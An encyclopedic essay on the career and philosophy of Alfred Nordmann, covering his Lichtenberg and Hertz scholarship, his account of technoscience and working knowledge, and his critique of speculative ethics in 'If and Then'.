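# Alfred Nordmann: his career and his philosophy of technoscience

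## Training and the South Carolina years, 1976 to 2002

Alfred Nordmann is a German philosopher and historian of science. He taught at the University of South Carolina from 1988 to 2002 and then held a chair of philosophy at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) until 2022. He is best known for his account of technoscience, which is research that doesn't separate representing nature from intervening in it and that typically ends in a demonstrated capacity for control. People who argue about AI risk cite his 2007 paper "If and Then", which criticizes ethical debate that treats imagined technologies as if they were arriving. His objection, if it holds, applies to the many arguments about future AI that start from a machine nobody has yet built and conclude that it deserves our attention now.

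### From Lichtenberg to Merton

Nordmann began his studies in 1976 with a year of philosophy and general studies at Tübingen, then moved to Hamburg to study philosophy, modern German literature and the history of science (Nordmann 2023, *Curriculum vitae*). His 1981 master's thesis was on Georg Christoph Lichtenberg's concept of science and his aphoristic style. Lichtenberg (1742–1799) taught physics at Göttingen and is now best known for the short, often joking remarks that filled his notebooks. Nordmann kept working on the subject, and in 1986 he published one article on Lichtenberg's use of the subjunctive and another on how a 1794 textbook compared "incommensurable" theories, meaning theories without a common measure. From 2003 to 2009 he was president of the Lichtenberg Society and ran its annual conferences.

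In 1981 he went to Columbia University in New York, at first as a visiting student in philosophy and the sociology of science. From 1983 to 1985 he was research associate to Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who had described science as an institution with its own norms and system of credit. The two co-wrote a historical appendix to Merton's 1984 article on Pietism and science. Merton's influence shows more in Nordmann's dissertation, *Abduction, Dispositions, and Alternatives in Science* (Nordmann 1985), which he wrote in English and submitted at Hamburg in 1985. He received the doctorate the following year. Lothar Schäfer supervised the dissertation, and Nordmann thanks Schäfer and Merton in it before anyone else. The text has been available in TU Darmstadt's open repository since 2013.

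### The dissertation: scientists as constrained opportunists

Nordmann argues that philosophers should describe the alternatives scientists choose between and the arguments the scientific community lets them use, instead of trying to prove that scientists are rational.

Nordmann disagrees with Imre Lakatos, who had proposed to test rival accounts of scientific method against history. For Lakatos, the best account is the one that shows more of great science to have been rational. Nordmann tries this test on a single event. In 1800 the chemist Joseph Priestley published a defence of phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly give off, long after most chemists had sided with Lavoisier. One historian will call this a refusal to accept a falsification, another a reminder of unsolved problems, and a third an outburst against France. Each description suits a different theory of science,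 so nobody can say which theory explains the event best. Lakatos avoided this problem by requiring every theory to explain the event *as a rational act*.

Nordmann grants that this makes the theories comparable, but he shows that the contest has an absurd winner, the law that whatever scientists do as scientists is rational. This law covers every case but is uninformative. To disqualify it, we would need a rule for what counts as a good explanation, and that rule would already be a theory of scientific method, which is what the contest was supposed to select.

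His solution is to treat scientists as ordinary decision-makers, with no special rationality, and to look for what is distinctive about science in the constraints on them. Karl Popper's demand that theories be falsifiable then becomes a "methodological posture" that scientists can adopt when it helps their case, rather than a verdict on science. Nordmann calls the set of argumentative moves admissible at a given time an argumentation repertoire, and he includes Merton's norms in it. Lakatos had left the dispute over who first discovered Neptune to sociologists because he placed it outside the rational history of science, but Nordmann considers a scientist's insistence on due credit a legitimate scientific argument.

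On this account, the scientist is an opportunist, a word that Paul Feyerabend had already used. Scientists may want fame, the glory of God or a new social order, but the community restricts the arguments so tightly that truth is the only goal the institution as a whole can effectively promote. Abduction, the first word of the title, is Charles Sanders Peirce's term for the step of proposing a hypothesis. Nordmann conjectured that ideology can enter most easily at that step and that public justification later filters it out. He returned to the idea in *The Hypothesis of Reality and the Reality of Hypotheses*, a later essay on Peirce with a motto from Lichtenberg. There he describes a hypothesis as a "productive anticipation of reality".

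Nordmann admits that the evidence for this account is rather thin. Its one historical test is the reception of Darwin's natural selection, a case study that he says "remains essentially unwritten". The theory can also make sense of any single choice without explaining why most biologists ended up making the same one, since Darwin's opponents could have gone on producing admissible arguments. Nordmann guesses that the opponents either died out or came to lose more by holding out than by giving in.

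### The theatre, and instruments that put facts on show

After teaching in Tübingen and spending a year as visiting assistant professor at Virginia Tech (1986/87), Nordmann joined South Carolina's philosophy department in 1988 and later became associate professor there. Throughout this period he also worked as a dramaturg, the member of a theatre company who works on the text and advises the director. He held this role at theatres in Tübingen, Konstanz and Hannover, taking leave from 1991 to 1993 for the Konstanz post. He wrote on productions of Chekhov, Kleist and Sam Shepard, and from 1999 he also held an adjunct position in South Carolina's theatre department.

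Nordmann also used the image of a stage in his philosophy of science. *Facts-Well-Put* (Baird and Nordmann 1994), written with his South Carolina colleague Davis Baird, describes the glass receiver of an eighteenth-century air pump, with a bird suffocating inside, as a stage sealed off from its spectators yet transparent to them. The paper is about instruments meant to produce one phenomenon vividly and every time, whatever anyone thinks the phenomenon is, rather than to measure something or test a hypothesis.

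The clearest example is the pulse glass, a narrow tube with a bulb at each end, partly filled with water or alcohol, emptied of air and sealed. The pressure inside is so low that the warmth of a hand makes the liquid boil. Benjamin Franklin, who described it in a letter of 1768, bored a hole through the panelling of his window seat so that cold air reached one end while the room warmed the other, and bubbles then passed through the tube day and night. He did not understand the effect, which seemed to him a kind of perpetual motion and also a case of something coming from nothing. James Watt thought it showed how boiling depends on pressure, and noted that his own improvement of the steam engine had probably come first. William Hyde Wollaston thought it showed the transmission of cold. Baird and Nordmann count nine such descriptions, down to the modern "reversible isothermal transformation",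 though the glass behaved the same way under all of them.

The pulse glass also became useful before there was an accepted explanation of how it worked. Wollaston turned it into the cryophorus, in which ice water around one bulb freezes the water in the other at a distance of three feet or more. J. F. Daniell built a thermometer into the cryophorus to make an instrument for finding the dew point. The accepted explanation was a by-product of later work on the gas laws that did not draw on the pulse glass.

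Another of the paper's cases is Lichtenberg, who noticed that dust settled in stars and branching figures on a very large electrophore, a resin plate that holds an electric charge. He hoped the figures would show whether electricity consists of one fluid or two. He proposed the neutral signs +E and −E so that both sides could use his results, and this convention helped make the dispute obsolete. As the dispute faded, the figures lost their theoretical interest. Much later, Chester Carlson, the inventor of xerography, traced his process back to them.

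Baird and Nordmann openly chose instruments that fit their argument. They borrow Max Weber's notion of an ideal type, which sharpens one feature for study without claiming to sort every case. The paper therefore cannot show how much of science works this way, but it does challenge any account on which experiments matter only as tests of theories. The autonomy is also only relative, in their own word, since somebody had to know how to evacuate and seal the glass.

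*Facts-Well-Put* remarks in passing that knowing how to produce a phenomenon is a radically different kind of knowledge from knowing why it occurs. This can be read as an early form of what Nordmann later called working knowledge, the ability to make something work, which shows itself in the thing made. Nordmann gives some support for this reading. On the University of South Carolina's *Alfred Nordmann* page, he describes his research as a study of how the sciences bring theory and reality into agreement and how the technosciences produce working knowledge. He also published *Facts-Well-Put* in German in 2022, in a collection he co-edited. Baird developed the idea differently in *Thing Knowledge*, which argues that instruments can themselves express knowledge.

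### Hertz and the limits of physics

Nordmann's interest in Heinrich Hertz, the physicist who first produced radio waves, centered on theory and its limits. In March 1994, a hundred years after Hertz's death, Nordmann, Baird and their colleague R.I.G. Hughes held a conference on Hertz in South Carolina, and a volume followed in 1998. Nordmann's chapter, *Everything could be different*, opens with Weber's picture of the scientist as an ascetic whose heroism lies in self-denial. He developed the argument further in *The Mechanics of Representation and the Problem of Life*, an essay that grew out of a lecture from 2000.

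Hertz's last book, *The Principles of Mechanics*, rebuilds mechanics without force as a basic concept. It replaces Newton's three laws with one: a free system, meaning one subject only to its own internal and lawful connections, stays at rest or moves uniformly along a straightest path. Nordmann reads this law as a way to select motions. Hertz starts from all thinkable motions, keeps those that are mechanically possible, narrows them to those possible at any time whatever, and finally picks out those that obey the law, which should be exactly the motions that occur. Hertz puts the question of why the law holds outside physics.

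If heat or action at a distance appears to set a body in motion, the physicist can save the law by supposing that hidden masses were already moving. Organisms are harder to reconcile with it because they seem to start new motion, and the law only allows existing motion to continue. For living things, Hertz treats the law as only a permissible hypothesis, and says that a question about them which contradicts it is not a mechanical question.

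Hertz counts this restriction as a merit, and Nordmann tries to explain why. To predict something, he argues, the mind needs a model whose consequences follow automatically, as they do in a calculation. Such a model can agree only with things that also keep to their course. Living beings therefore fall outside predictive science because of how representation works, and more data would not change this.

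This claim is stronger than the one in the paragraphs Nordmann quotes. Hertz leaves open the possibility that organisms obey the law, and would supplement his mechanics only if somebody proved that they do not. He is cautious because, he says, extending the law to all of nature would offend a sound and natural feeling, a reason that may have more to do with Hertz himself than with physics. The reading also conflicts with an older one that grouped Hertz with Ernst Mach as a positivist hostile to metaphysics. According to *Mach and Hertz*, the contributors to the 1998 volume tended not to adopt the positivist reading, but did not argue against it either.

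### Wittgenstein and what can be said

Ludwig Wittgenstein cites Hertz's book in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), where he treats sentences as pictures of possible states of affairs and tries to set the limits of what language can say. He remarks there that the problems of life would remain untouched even if science had answered all its questions. On Nordmann's reading, Hertz had built this boundary between science and the problems of life into mechanics. Nordmann gave a lecture in 2000 with Hertz, Wittgenstein and "the problem of life" in its title. In 2002 he published an article on the scientific and engineering background of the *Tractatus*, and in 2005 a short paper linking the two men through the picture theory and the critique of causality. He deliberately left Wittgenstein out of the essay on Hertz, because philosophers had for too long valued Hertz only for his influence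 on others.

He also edited Wittgenstein's writings with James Klagge, a philosopher at Virginia Tech. *Philosophical Occasions* (1993) collects shorter writings from 1912 to 1951 in over 500 pages, and *Public and Private Occasions* (2003) contains diaries from the 1930s. In a 1999 talk, Nordmann asked whether we ought to be reading the diaries. He and Klagge reissued them in 2023 as a separate book, *Movements of Thought*.

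Cambridge University Press published his *Wittgenstein's Tractatus: An Introduction* in 2005. Any introduction to the *Tractatus* has to deal with its ending, where Wittgenstein declares his own sentences nonsensical and tells the reader to throw them away. Nordmann had been approaching this problem through literary form for years, drawing on his study of Lichtenberg. He lists a talk of 1991 on the "aphoristic argument" of the *Tractatus*, one of 2000 on aphoristic style and experiment in Goethe, Lichtenberg and Wittgenstein, and one of 2003 on the *Tractatus* as aphorism and thought experiment.

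Nordmann himself made some of the later connections to this work. His *Literaturverzeichnis / Publications* lists a "Tractarian perspective on consensus in science" (2014), which returns to the problem his dissertation left open, and "A Feeling for the Work as a Limited Whole" (2018), which applies Wittgenstein's phrase about the world to things people make. A link to "If and Then" is more speculative, but his years of work on Lichtenberg's subjunctives and the limits of sense had prepared him well to notice when an argument moves from "might" to "must".

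## The Darmstadt chair and the philosophy of technoscience, from 2002

### How nanotechnology became his subject

Nordmann took up the chair at TU Darmstadt in 2002 but kept an adjunct post in South Carolina. His old colleagues there drew him into nanotechnology, the attempt to make and control structures a few billionths of a metre across. In 2002/03 the US National Science Foundation gave the South Carolina group a grant to study the technology's societal and ethical implications. Schummer, a philosopher trained in chemistry, directed research on the project and helped to organise the conference "Discovering the Nanoscale" in Columbia, South Carolina, in March 2003. Darmstadt hosted a conference of the same name that year, and Baird, Nordmann and Schummer published a volume with that title in 2004.

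Schummer then spent four years at Darmstadt as a research fellow. Nordmann, who had meanwhile written the report of a European expert group on converging technologies, headed an office for nanotechnology studies there from 2006 to 2010. Darmstadt also joined Durham, Twente and Coimbra in DEEPEN, a project on public participation in the ethics of nanotechnology that the European Commission funded from 2006 to 2009.

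The field was a natural interest for Nordmann, who had written on Hertz and on the pulse glass. Its researchers were producing striking effects with very little theory of their own, and he wanted to know what sort of knowledge that was.

### Pulling nature and technology apart

*Science after the End of Science?* (Nordmann, Radder and Schiemann 2011) credits Gilbert Hottois with introducing the term "technoscience" and Bruno Latour and Donna Haraway with making it popular. Latour and Haraway used it to say that science and technology had never really been separate, whereas Nordmann uses it to distinguish between two kinds of research.

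Nordmann starts from Ian Hacking's distinction between representing the world and intervening in it. *Collapse of Distance* (Nordmann 2006) defines technoscientific research as research in which nobody can separate the two "even in principle". The qualification matters because experimenters have always intervened. Eighteenth-century theories of gases dealt with effects that occurred only inside an air pump, which he and Baird had compared to a stage. But the experimenters could still distinguish the vacuum they had made from what nature did in it, such as making the mercury fall.

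Nordmann calls this sorting the "work of purification", a term he borrows from Latour. The moment when a chemist chooses to combine two substances is accidental, but how they react is a matter of natural law. On this view, scientists keep doing this sorting so that they can test theories against a world that nobody made.

His standard counterexample is the OncoMouse, which genetic engineers designed to develop cancer. Its tumours are partly the technician's work, so researchers cannot observe them as a purely natural phenomenon. Researchers learn to control the disease in the mouse, and what they can infer from it about human patients becomes a pressing question only when clinical trials begin.

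Nordmann (2011), in *The Age of Technoscience*, adds that purification is now impossible where human design reaches all the way into the object. It is also unnecessary where researchers only want to show that they can control something, because the demonstration holds whoever or whatever is responsible for the result. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson have to rule out that their apparatus created the signal, but researchers growing carbon nanotubes have no such worry, since they want an artefact. The historian Peter Galison calls this attitude "ontological indifference".

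In *Science vs. Technoscience* (2011), Nordmann, Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues warn against using the distinction to classify laboratories as one or the other. Science and technoscience are ideal types in Weber's sense, like the instruments in "Facts-Well-Put", and most researchers have learned to play both roles.

### A molecule that switches a current

In 1999 the chemists and engineers Chen, Reed, Rawlett and Tour reported in *Science* on an electronic device made with organic molecules. It passed far more current in its "on" state than in its "off" state, and over part of its range the current fell as the voltage rose. The journal's reviewers asked for an explanation, so the team suggested a plausible mechanism and called for more theory and experiments. In *Philosophy of NanoTechnoScience*, Nordmann (2008) thinks they did so reluctantly. They wanted to show that they could reliably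 pass a current where nobody had before, and another mechanism would have served them just as well.

Applied to this device, the contrast between science and technoscience comes out roughly like this:

| | Described as science | Described as technoscience |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | An account of how electrons cross the molecule, which the experiment could refute | A stock of finished theories from which researchers borrow whatever helps |
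| Evidence | Measured currents that match or miss the predicted values | A repeatable performance, recorded as a curve |
| Object | A molecule with lasting properties, which the electrodes merely bring out | The molecule in its device, of interest for what it can be made to do |
| Success | A better-supported statement about electron transport | A current that switches reliably |

Werner Heisenberg called a theory "closed" when it has reached its final form and holds wherever its concepts apply. His examples included Newtonian mechanics and non-relativistic quantum mechanics. Nordmann argues that nanoscale researchers have many closed theories, but none made for the region between the classical and the quantum world, so they extend the ones they have. One group may describe a current through a molecule in terms of quantum chemistry and another in terms of electrical engineering, without either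 trying to prove the other wrong.

He concedes in his notes that this is a bold claim. Work on giant magnetoresistance, a large change in electrical resistance under a magnetic field, did lead to new theory. The philosopher Eric Winsberg suggested to him that stretching a theory and applying it in the ordinary way may differ only in degree. The 1999 paper can also be read differently, since reviewers who insist on a mechanism are still holding the authors to the standards of science.

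Nordmann sees a serious drawback in working with borrowed theories, because they can only rule things out. Anything they don't rule out then looks possible, which makes technical possibility hardly more demanding than logical possibility. Published papers report what worked but leave out the struggle to keep an effect stable. A team might spend years on phenomena that will never be robust enough to go into a product, and the field has no theoretical language for saying so.

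### The collapse of distance

A representation has to be about something other than itself, and Nordmann calls the gap between the representation and its object "distance". He thinks classical science handled this gap skillfully. Antoine Lavoisier used the balance to decide between chemical theories. If the weights before and after a reaction didn't match, that counted against the hypothesis. Hertz went further and said that a model need not resemble the thing it models, as long as its consequences keep matching what happens. Checking agreement then means comparing two numbers, and nobody is tempted to confuse the model with reality. Nineteenth-century chemists who built models of molecules out of sticks and balls regarded them as teaching aids.

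By the collapse of distance, Nordmann means that a researcher stops treating a model as a representation and works on it as a substitute for the real thing. For example, a researcher might compare an image computed from electron-microscope measurements with a simulation whose software draws the output to look like a microscope image. If the two match, the researcher infers that the simulated process is probably the one at work in the sample. The researcher now relies on likeness where numbers were once used, and this works best when no visual clues distinguish the pictures.

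He calls the attitude a "new animism" and likens the OncoMouse to a voodoo doll, because people who work on the mouse think they are working on cancer itself. At the end of the essay he admits that the charge will seem exaggerated at best, since simulations consist of well-tested algorithms and give far better control than any doll.

Nordmann's own example, from a 1987 paper by Merkle and Smith, is less extreme than the label. Merkle and Smith compared calculated and experimental images of atoms at grain boundaries, the seams where crystals meet. They found reasonably good agreement, but they had not forgotten that one of the images was a model, since they also noted small differences around the open spaces at the core and promised to discuss them.

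The philosopher Martin Carrier objected that researchers will always return to the question of what their models represent when something fails. Nordmann replies that a laboratory can go a long time without failing, and that when something goes wrong the staff may just adjust the parameters again. He points to the many drugs that work in animals and then fail in people as a sign of how loosely animal models represent patients. But that example also supports Carrier, because researchers can't ignore the difference between mouse and patient in a clinical trial, though they may discover it late and at great expense.

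Nordmann concludes that philosophers have to restore the question of what a model is a model of, and that technoscience has no objectivity without them. His disagreement with Carrier is largely about whether laboratories can restore that question without philosophers.

### Working knowledge

In 2008 Nordmann called the product of such research "skill knowledge"; he later called it "working knowledge". In an ordinary scientific article, researchers state a hypothesis and weigh evidence for it, whereas in a technoscientific article they testify that they have learned to do something. Reading the article won't teach anyone the skill, but it serves as a challenge to other laboratories to acquire it. Nordmann and Schwarz give the example of organic molecules that researchers present as wires able to carry surprisingly large currents.

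Other people can acquire the capability he describes, and it involves a grasp of causes. Unlike a theory, a skill can't be true or false, so the sensible question is whether it is robust, meaning whether the effect recurs reliably when people repeat the same action.

The steam engine is the familiar example of a machine that worked before anyone understood how heat relates to work. Its builders used pumps and valves, which craftsmen knew well. Nordmann points out that the parts of a nanotechnological device are different. They include algorithms, measuring instruments and the habits of trained scientists, so a great deal of science goes into the device. The result is an ability, which doesn't require a complete theory of how the parts interact.

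On the page *Main Questions and Fields of Research*, Nordmann discusses working knowledge alongside Baird's "thing knowledge". His own interest is in how people make things work together. He calls the rules for composing things a "grammar of things", and he thinks mechanical, electrical and software engineers each have their own. The virtue he associates with working knowledge is *Sachlichkeit*, roughly a matter-of-fact attention to the thing at hand.

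A clinical trial tests a statement, for instance that a drug works and has tolerable side effects. If researchers can't reach that kind of certainty about a nanoparticle, Nordmann would have toxicologists, epidemiologists and occupational-health specialists work together, and society would sometimes have to accept an unknown risk for a large benefit. This is difficult to reconcile with his complaint that the field cannot state the limits of its control. Reliable performance so far is good evidence, but without some account of those limits it is hard to say how far that evidence applies.

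### Has there been an epochal break?

*Science Transformed?* (2011), which Nordmann edited with the philosophers Hans Radder and Gregor Schiemann, is a collection of essays on whether technoscience, if it differs from science, replaced it at some point. The book appeared in German in 2014 and in Chinese in 2021. The editors open with a dispute in *Nature Nanotechnology*. Thomas Vogt, Davis Baird and Chris Robinson had written in 2007 that it was morally bankrupt to pretend that nanotechnology was pure science. The physicist Philip Moriarty replied that the moral bankruptcy lay in running publicly funded research for the market.

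Nordmann is the only editor who defends the break, and he concedes that he can't force anyone to see it. A historian who studies laboratories closely will find many different sciences, each changing in its own way, while one who takes a very broad view will find people fitting models to phenomena, as they always have. In his view, the break is visible only at an intermediate level, where one can see what he calls the scientific enterprise, a shared project tied to the Enlightenment. Its members believed they were contributing to an unending search for truth, even when they were solving practical problems, as Louis Pasteur did.

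In Nordmann's account, the technoscientific enterprise has no such mission. Researchers match the capabilities they have to the problems society presents, and they seek innovation rather than the progress their predecessors sought. He does not think the results are worse than those of traditional science, and he allows that they may be more reliable. But he fears losing an institution for "organized scepticism", Merton's phrase for the scientific habit of doubting every claim in public.

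He also concedes much continuity between science and technoscience. Technoscience depends on scientific knowledge, and universities still train physicists and biologists in the older ideals. Individual researchers are often divided between the two and feel this as a conflict.

The strongest reply in the book comes from his co-editor. In *We Are Not Witnesses to a New Scientific Revolution*, Schiemann (2011) accepts that research has changed a lot in the past fifty years, but he places the important turn in the nineteenth century, when much of what people now call new was already under way. Around that time, Hermann von Helmholtz and others gave up the hope of final truth and came to treat scientific knowledge as hypothetical. States began to pay for laboratories, and it became clear that science could be very useful without answering its deepest questions about knowledge.

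Schiemann also addresses the OncoMouse directly. He proposes that technology is whatever we can trace back to human action, and that by this standard we can usually still tell it from nature. Even a layperson can see that the mouse is a living animal that people have badly damaged. In his view, people did not create its life, and its suffering, which moves us to pity, is a part of nature still present in the laboratory. He admits that the line is hard to draw for more and more objects, but says we are a long way from being able to draw it only in exceptional cases.

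This is a good answer to the claim that purification has become impossible. It is a weaker answer to the claim that researchers no longer need it, because they can lose interest in a distinction that a philosopher can still make. Historical evidence is needed to establish whether and when researchers lost interest, and Nordmann says that his chapter can't supply enough of it.

Other contributors doubted the break for different reasons. Carrier argued that remaking the world had always been a goal of modern science but had only now become achievable. The historian Cyrus Mody found features of technoscience in Kelvin's work on the telegraph and even in Galileo's dealings with the Medici. In a separate article, *When does the co-evolution of technology and science overturn into technoscience?*, Fiedeler (2011) described a mixture of knowledge and intervention that had been growing since modern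 science began.

The most damaging criticism concerns the way Nordmann argues. Peter Taylor, reviewing *Science Transformed?*, mentions Karl Möbius, whose work on oyster farming led him to an early theory of ecosystems, and Gregor Mendel, whose abbot belonged to a society of sheep breeders. Taylor says that defining "science" by its devotion to the Enlightenment can exclude such people, but that the definition then already assumes the break. Nordmann's account can accommodate practical men like Pasteur, so it doesn't simply exclude applied work. But he also says that those who deny the break have already settled into the age of technoscience, and explaining away critics like this makes his thesis very hard to test. The criticism does less damage to his contrast between two aims of research than to his claim that one era gave way to another.

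### Editing

Nordmann has done much of his later work as an editor. Since 2013 he has edited the book series *History and Philosophy of Technoscience*, published first by Pickering and Chatto and then by Routledge. By his count, it had 23 volumes in June 2023. The series is for monographs and collections about research in its technological setting, on subjects from alchemy to nanotechnology. One of its guiding questions is how researchers make things reliable when they don't fully understand them.

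Nordmann edits the *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie*, a German yearbook for the philosophy of technology, with colleagues including Petra Gehring, Christoph Hubig and Andreas Kaminski. Diaphanes published it from 2015, and Nomos took over in 2017. Eight volumes had come out by 2022, and more were in preparation in 2023. It includes interviews and debates as well as essays. The first volume has Nordmann's piece on *Werkwissen* (working knowledge), and later ones have his interview with the political theorist Langdon Winner and his debate with the design researcher Pelle Ehn.

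He is also a founding co-editor of *Technology and Language*, which started in 2020 and reached its seventh volume in 2026. The journal covers language as a technology, technology as a language, multilingualism, computer code and the theatre as a machine. His author page there lists eleven pieces. He has worked with Daria Bylieva on several of its special issues and has also edited a number of conference volumes with her.

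### Peace research, retirement and present posts

From 2015 to 2017 Nordmann headed IANUS, a Darmstadt research group on science, technology and peace. Scientists and engineers at the university have done research for peace for more than thirty years. During his time with the group, its philosophers studied how people talk about nuclear weapons and observed that the older debate about deterrence had given way to a concern with managing arsenals and keeping the weapons in the "right hands". After the university reorganised IANUS, Nordmann and others moved the philosophical work to the IANUS-Peacelab, which shares a makerspace with citizen scientists. One of the Peacelab's first projects was about the loss of insect species.

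He held the Darmstadt chair until 2022 and is now professor emeritus. He has been guest professor at Peter the Great St. Petersburg Polytechnic University since 2017 and was a visiting professor at the South China University of Technology in Guangzhou in 2018/19. His author page at *Technology and Language*, which includes an article from 2026, still lists him as guest professor in St. Petersburg and adjunct professor at the University of South Carolina. It also records that the Society for Philosophy and Technology elected him its president.

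## How he came to criticise speculative ethics, 2003 to 2010

### The European report on converging technologies

Nordmann came to the ethics of future technology through his work on a committee. In December 2001 the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce held a workshop on converging technologies, the expected joining of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). It forecast fast direct links between brains and machines, and one passage described a possible new sense that would let a person "gulp" down a book and have its contents ready for use. The European Commission wanted its own view, so in December 2003 it set up a group of 25 experts, with Kristine Bruland as chair and Nordmann as rapporteur. The group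 delivered its report the following July.

That report, *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004), defined these technologies as ones that enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal. The definition leaves the goal open, so somebody has to choose it. The Americans had chosen human performance. A Norwegian researcher, following the same pattern, suggested waters that produce more salmon. The European group recommended a process for setting many goals rather than a single one, and wanted social scientists and the public involved from the start. Its examples included treating obesity and processing natural language.

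The group also wanted research to focus on engineering *for* the mind and body, whereas the American report had favoured engineering *of* them. A memory implant changes the brain itself, while a better search tool changes the information available to it. The group admitted that the distinction is not sharp, since a new tool may also reshape how people think. Either approach could lead people to hand over their freedom to machines that act for them.

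The report includes a short piece of science fiction to show how much the visionaries were assuming. It describes a brain implant that gives its users access to expert knowledge. Five per cent of the implants never work, and another five per cent of users lose access within three months. Half of the rest have to close their eyes and concentrate. The implant fails as a product because a wristband that answers spoken questions does the same job and has been on sale for years. The story makes the good point that a feasible technology can still lose in the market to a more ordinary one.

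However, the report also states that convergent technologies will "for sure" shape daily life in Europe, a lapse into the kind of confidence Nordmann soon began to attack in other people. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of a later project on the subject, people came to see the group's concept as the official EU approach, and it inspired further research.

### From Oxford to "If and Then"

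In March 2006 Nordmann shared a panel with Bainbridge in Oxford, at a James Martin Institute forum called "Tomorrow's People". Newfield (2006), in *Nano-Punk for Tomorrow's People*, reports that speaker after speaker traced new human powers to accelerating technology. Bainbridge talked about "personality capture", for which he had answered 100,000 questions about himself. Nordmann spoke next and offered himself as a "reality check". He said that neither statistics nor the history of technology supported the exponential curves behind such hopes, and that the European report had a better vision of tomorrow's people than the American one. The next speaker, Shiv Visvanathan, complained that the myth behind the whole conversation had only two characters, Prometheus and Faust, and that the third world played no part in it.

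Nordmann developed the talk into three papers. The best known, *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007), appeared in the first volume of *NanoEthics*. In it he calls himself a "reluctant ethicist" and says he is insufficiently informed by ethical theory. He criticises speculative ethics, his name for ethical debate that makes an incredible future seem real and then endorses or condemns it. His criticism applies to both promoters and opponents of human enhancement, by which he means technology meant to remove or reduce people's ordinary limits, such as unlimited life extension or a direct link between minds. His criticism doesn't extend to glasses, cosmetic surgery or Viagra, which have effects today and leave those limits in place.

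The physicist Richard Jones heard a version of the argument at a meeting on the ethics of enhancement near Edinburgh, where Nordmann opened by saying that he was not really in favour of studying the subject at all. In *Against nanoethics*, Jones also writes that Nordmann wanted historians and statisticians to examine the inventor Ray Kurzweil's thesis of exponential growth, and a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing, the building of products molecule by molecule, is a real possibility. So Nordmann was willing to have people investigate the future, but he wanted them to check whether a predicted technology was plausible before they debated its consequences.

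### How the "if" disappears

Nordmann uses the term "if-and-then" for a statement that begins with a merely possible technology and ends with a consequence said to demand attention now. He calls the trick behind it foreshortening. It is true, for example, that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. The foreshortened version drops the condition, so that anyone who doubts today that research can bring immortality is already complicit in murder, and supporting the research becomes a duty.

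This example is more clear-cut than anything the promoters of life extension say in the paper. Nordmann quotes Aubrey de Grey, a leading advocate of anti-ageing research, as seeing no difference between preventing death through medicine and doing so by defeating ageing. De Grey does not accuse doubters of murder there. Other cases are better documented. A 2006 *Guardian* article described a future, thirty years off, in which brain implants were routine and life expectancy was 110. It called this "anything but" far-fetched because such scenarios had prompted fierce debate. James Wilsdon of the think tank Demos wrote of enhancement technologies moving from science fiction into the laboratory and eventually the marketplace, as if one step led to the next.

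Conflation instead makes the new technology look like more of the old. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had said that agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport are all attempts to transcend our nature. Nordmann replies that these things made the world more manageable for people who stayed as limited as before. A railway, for example, moves people quickly without making their bodies any less sluggish. Such technologies do change people, but they bring new dependencies along with new powers, and they often work through shared infrastructure, whereas the envisioned enhancements would serve one customer at a time.

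He then claims that all known technology is of this humbler kind. He expects counter-examples, and in a note he narrows the claim to technology "known to and understood by me". He lists vaccination among the things that merely produce effects on limited humans, though a vaccine changes the body from within and can do so for years. Elsewhere he says the distinction is between two attitudes, accepting human vulnerability and treating it as an unfortunate accident. That is easier to defend, but we cannot predict from a difference in attitude which devices engineers will be able to build.

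### From 2 bits a minute to the speed of speech

Nordmann's most detailed example comes from the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain-computer interfaces. Paralysed patients with implanted electrodes had learned to spell words on a screen by concentrating. They could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute by 2006. According to the minutes, communication might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

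Nordmann accepts the arithmetic and attacks the extrapolation, but the arithmetic is also wrong. The following calculation is not in his paper. If people speak 150 words a minute, with five letters to a word and 8 bits to a letter, as in his conversion, speech carries 6,000 bits a minute. The table projects three kinds of growth from 40 bits in 2006.

| Growth after 2006 | Bits a minute in 2020 | Reaches 6,000 in about |
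|---|---|---|
| Linear: 9.5 more bits each year, the average gain from 2002 to 2006 | 173 | 2633 |
| Exponential: twentyfold every four years, as from 2002 to 2006 | 1.4 million | 2013 |
| Exponential: doubling every two years | 5,120 | 2020 |

Neither exponential nor linear growth from the observed trend gives 2020. Constant exponential growth would have reached the speed of speech seven years earlier, and linear growth would have left patients in 2020 with about four words a minute. The forecast is nearly right if the number of words a minute doubles every two years, as computing power does in a common statement of Moore's Law. Nordmann suspected that the forecasters had Moore's Law in the back of their minds. The numbers fit his suspicion, although the lines he quotes include no calculation. Two data points are also far too few to tell one curve from another.

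His own objection is that the trend measures how fast patients can control a device by concentrating, and he sees no path from there to the speech-like communication of thought. A thought has content, and on some theories of language that content exists among people and not inside one brain. If so, faster spelling would not even be a first step towards reading thoughts. This is a fair objection to talk of mind reading, but the prediction in the minutes was only about speed. A device might reach that speed by picking up the brain's commands to the mouth, as researchers later did, even if no one had settled what a thought is.

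### Who has to prove what

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed a test for status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are. Someone who opposes raising human intelligence but would not want to lower it either seems to believe that it happens to be at its best level already, and Bostrom and Ord ask for a reason to think so.

Nordmann calls this a false choice between believing in a perfect status quo and endorsing enhancement. He also thinks it shifts the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, but here people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future have to show that they aren't biased. He compares this to creationists' claim that biologists must either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as its equal.

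The comparison is unfair. Bostrom and Ord address people who already judge enhancement to be bad, and ask whether that judgement is consistent. The answer doesn't depend on when the technology arrives. They also consider what other arguments an opponent might have, as Nordmann acknowledges in a note. In another note he concedes that the charge of a false choice doesn't apply straightforwardly to a second test in the same article. His complaint has more force against anyone who uses such a test to argue that enhancement should be on today's agenda.

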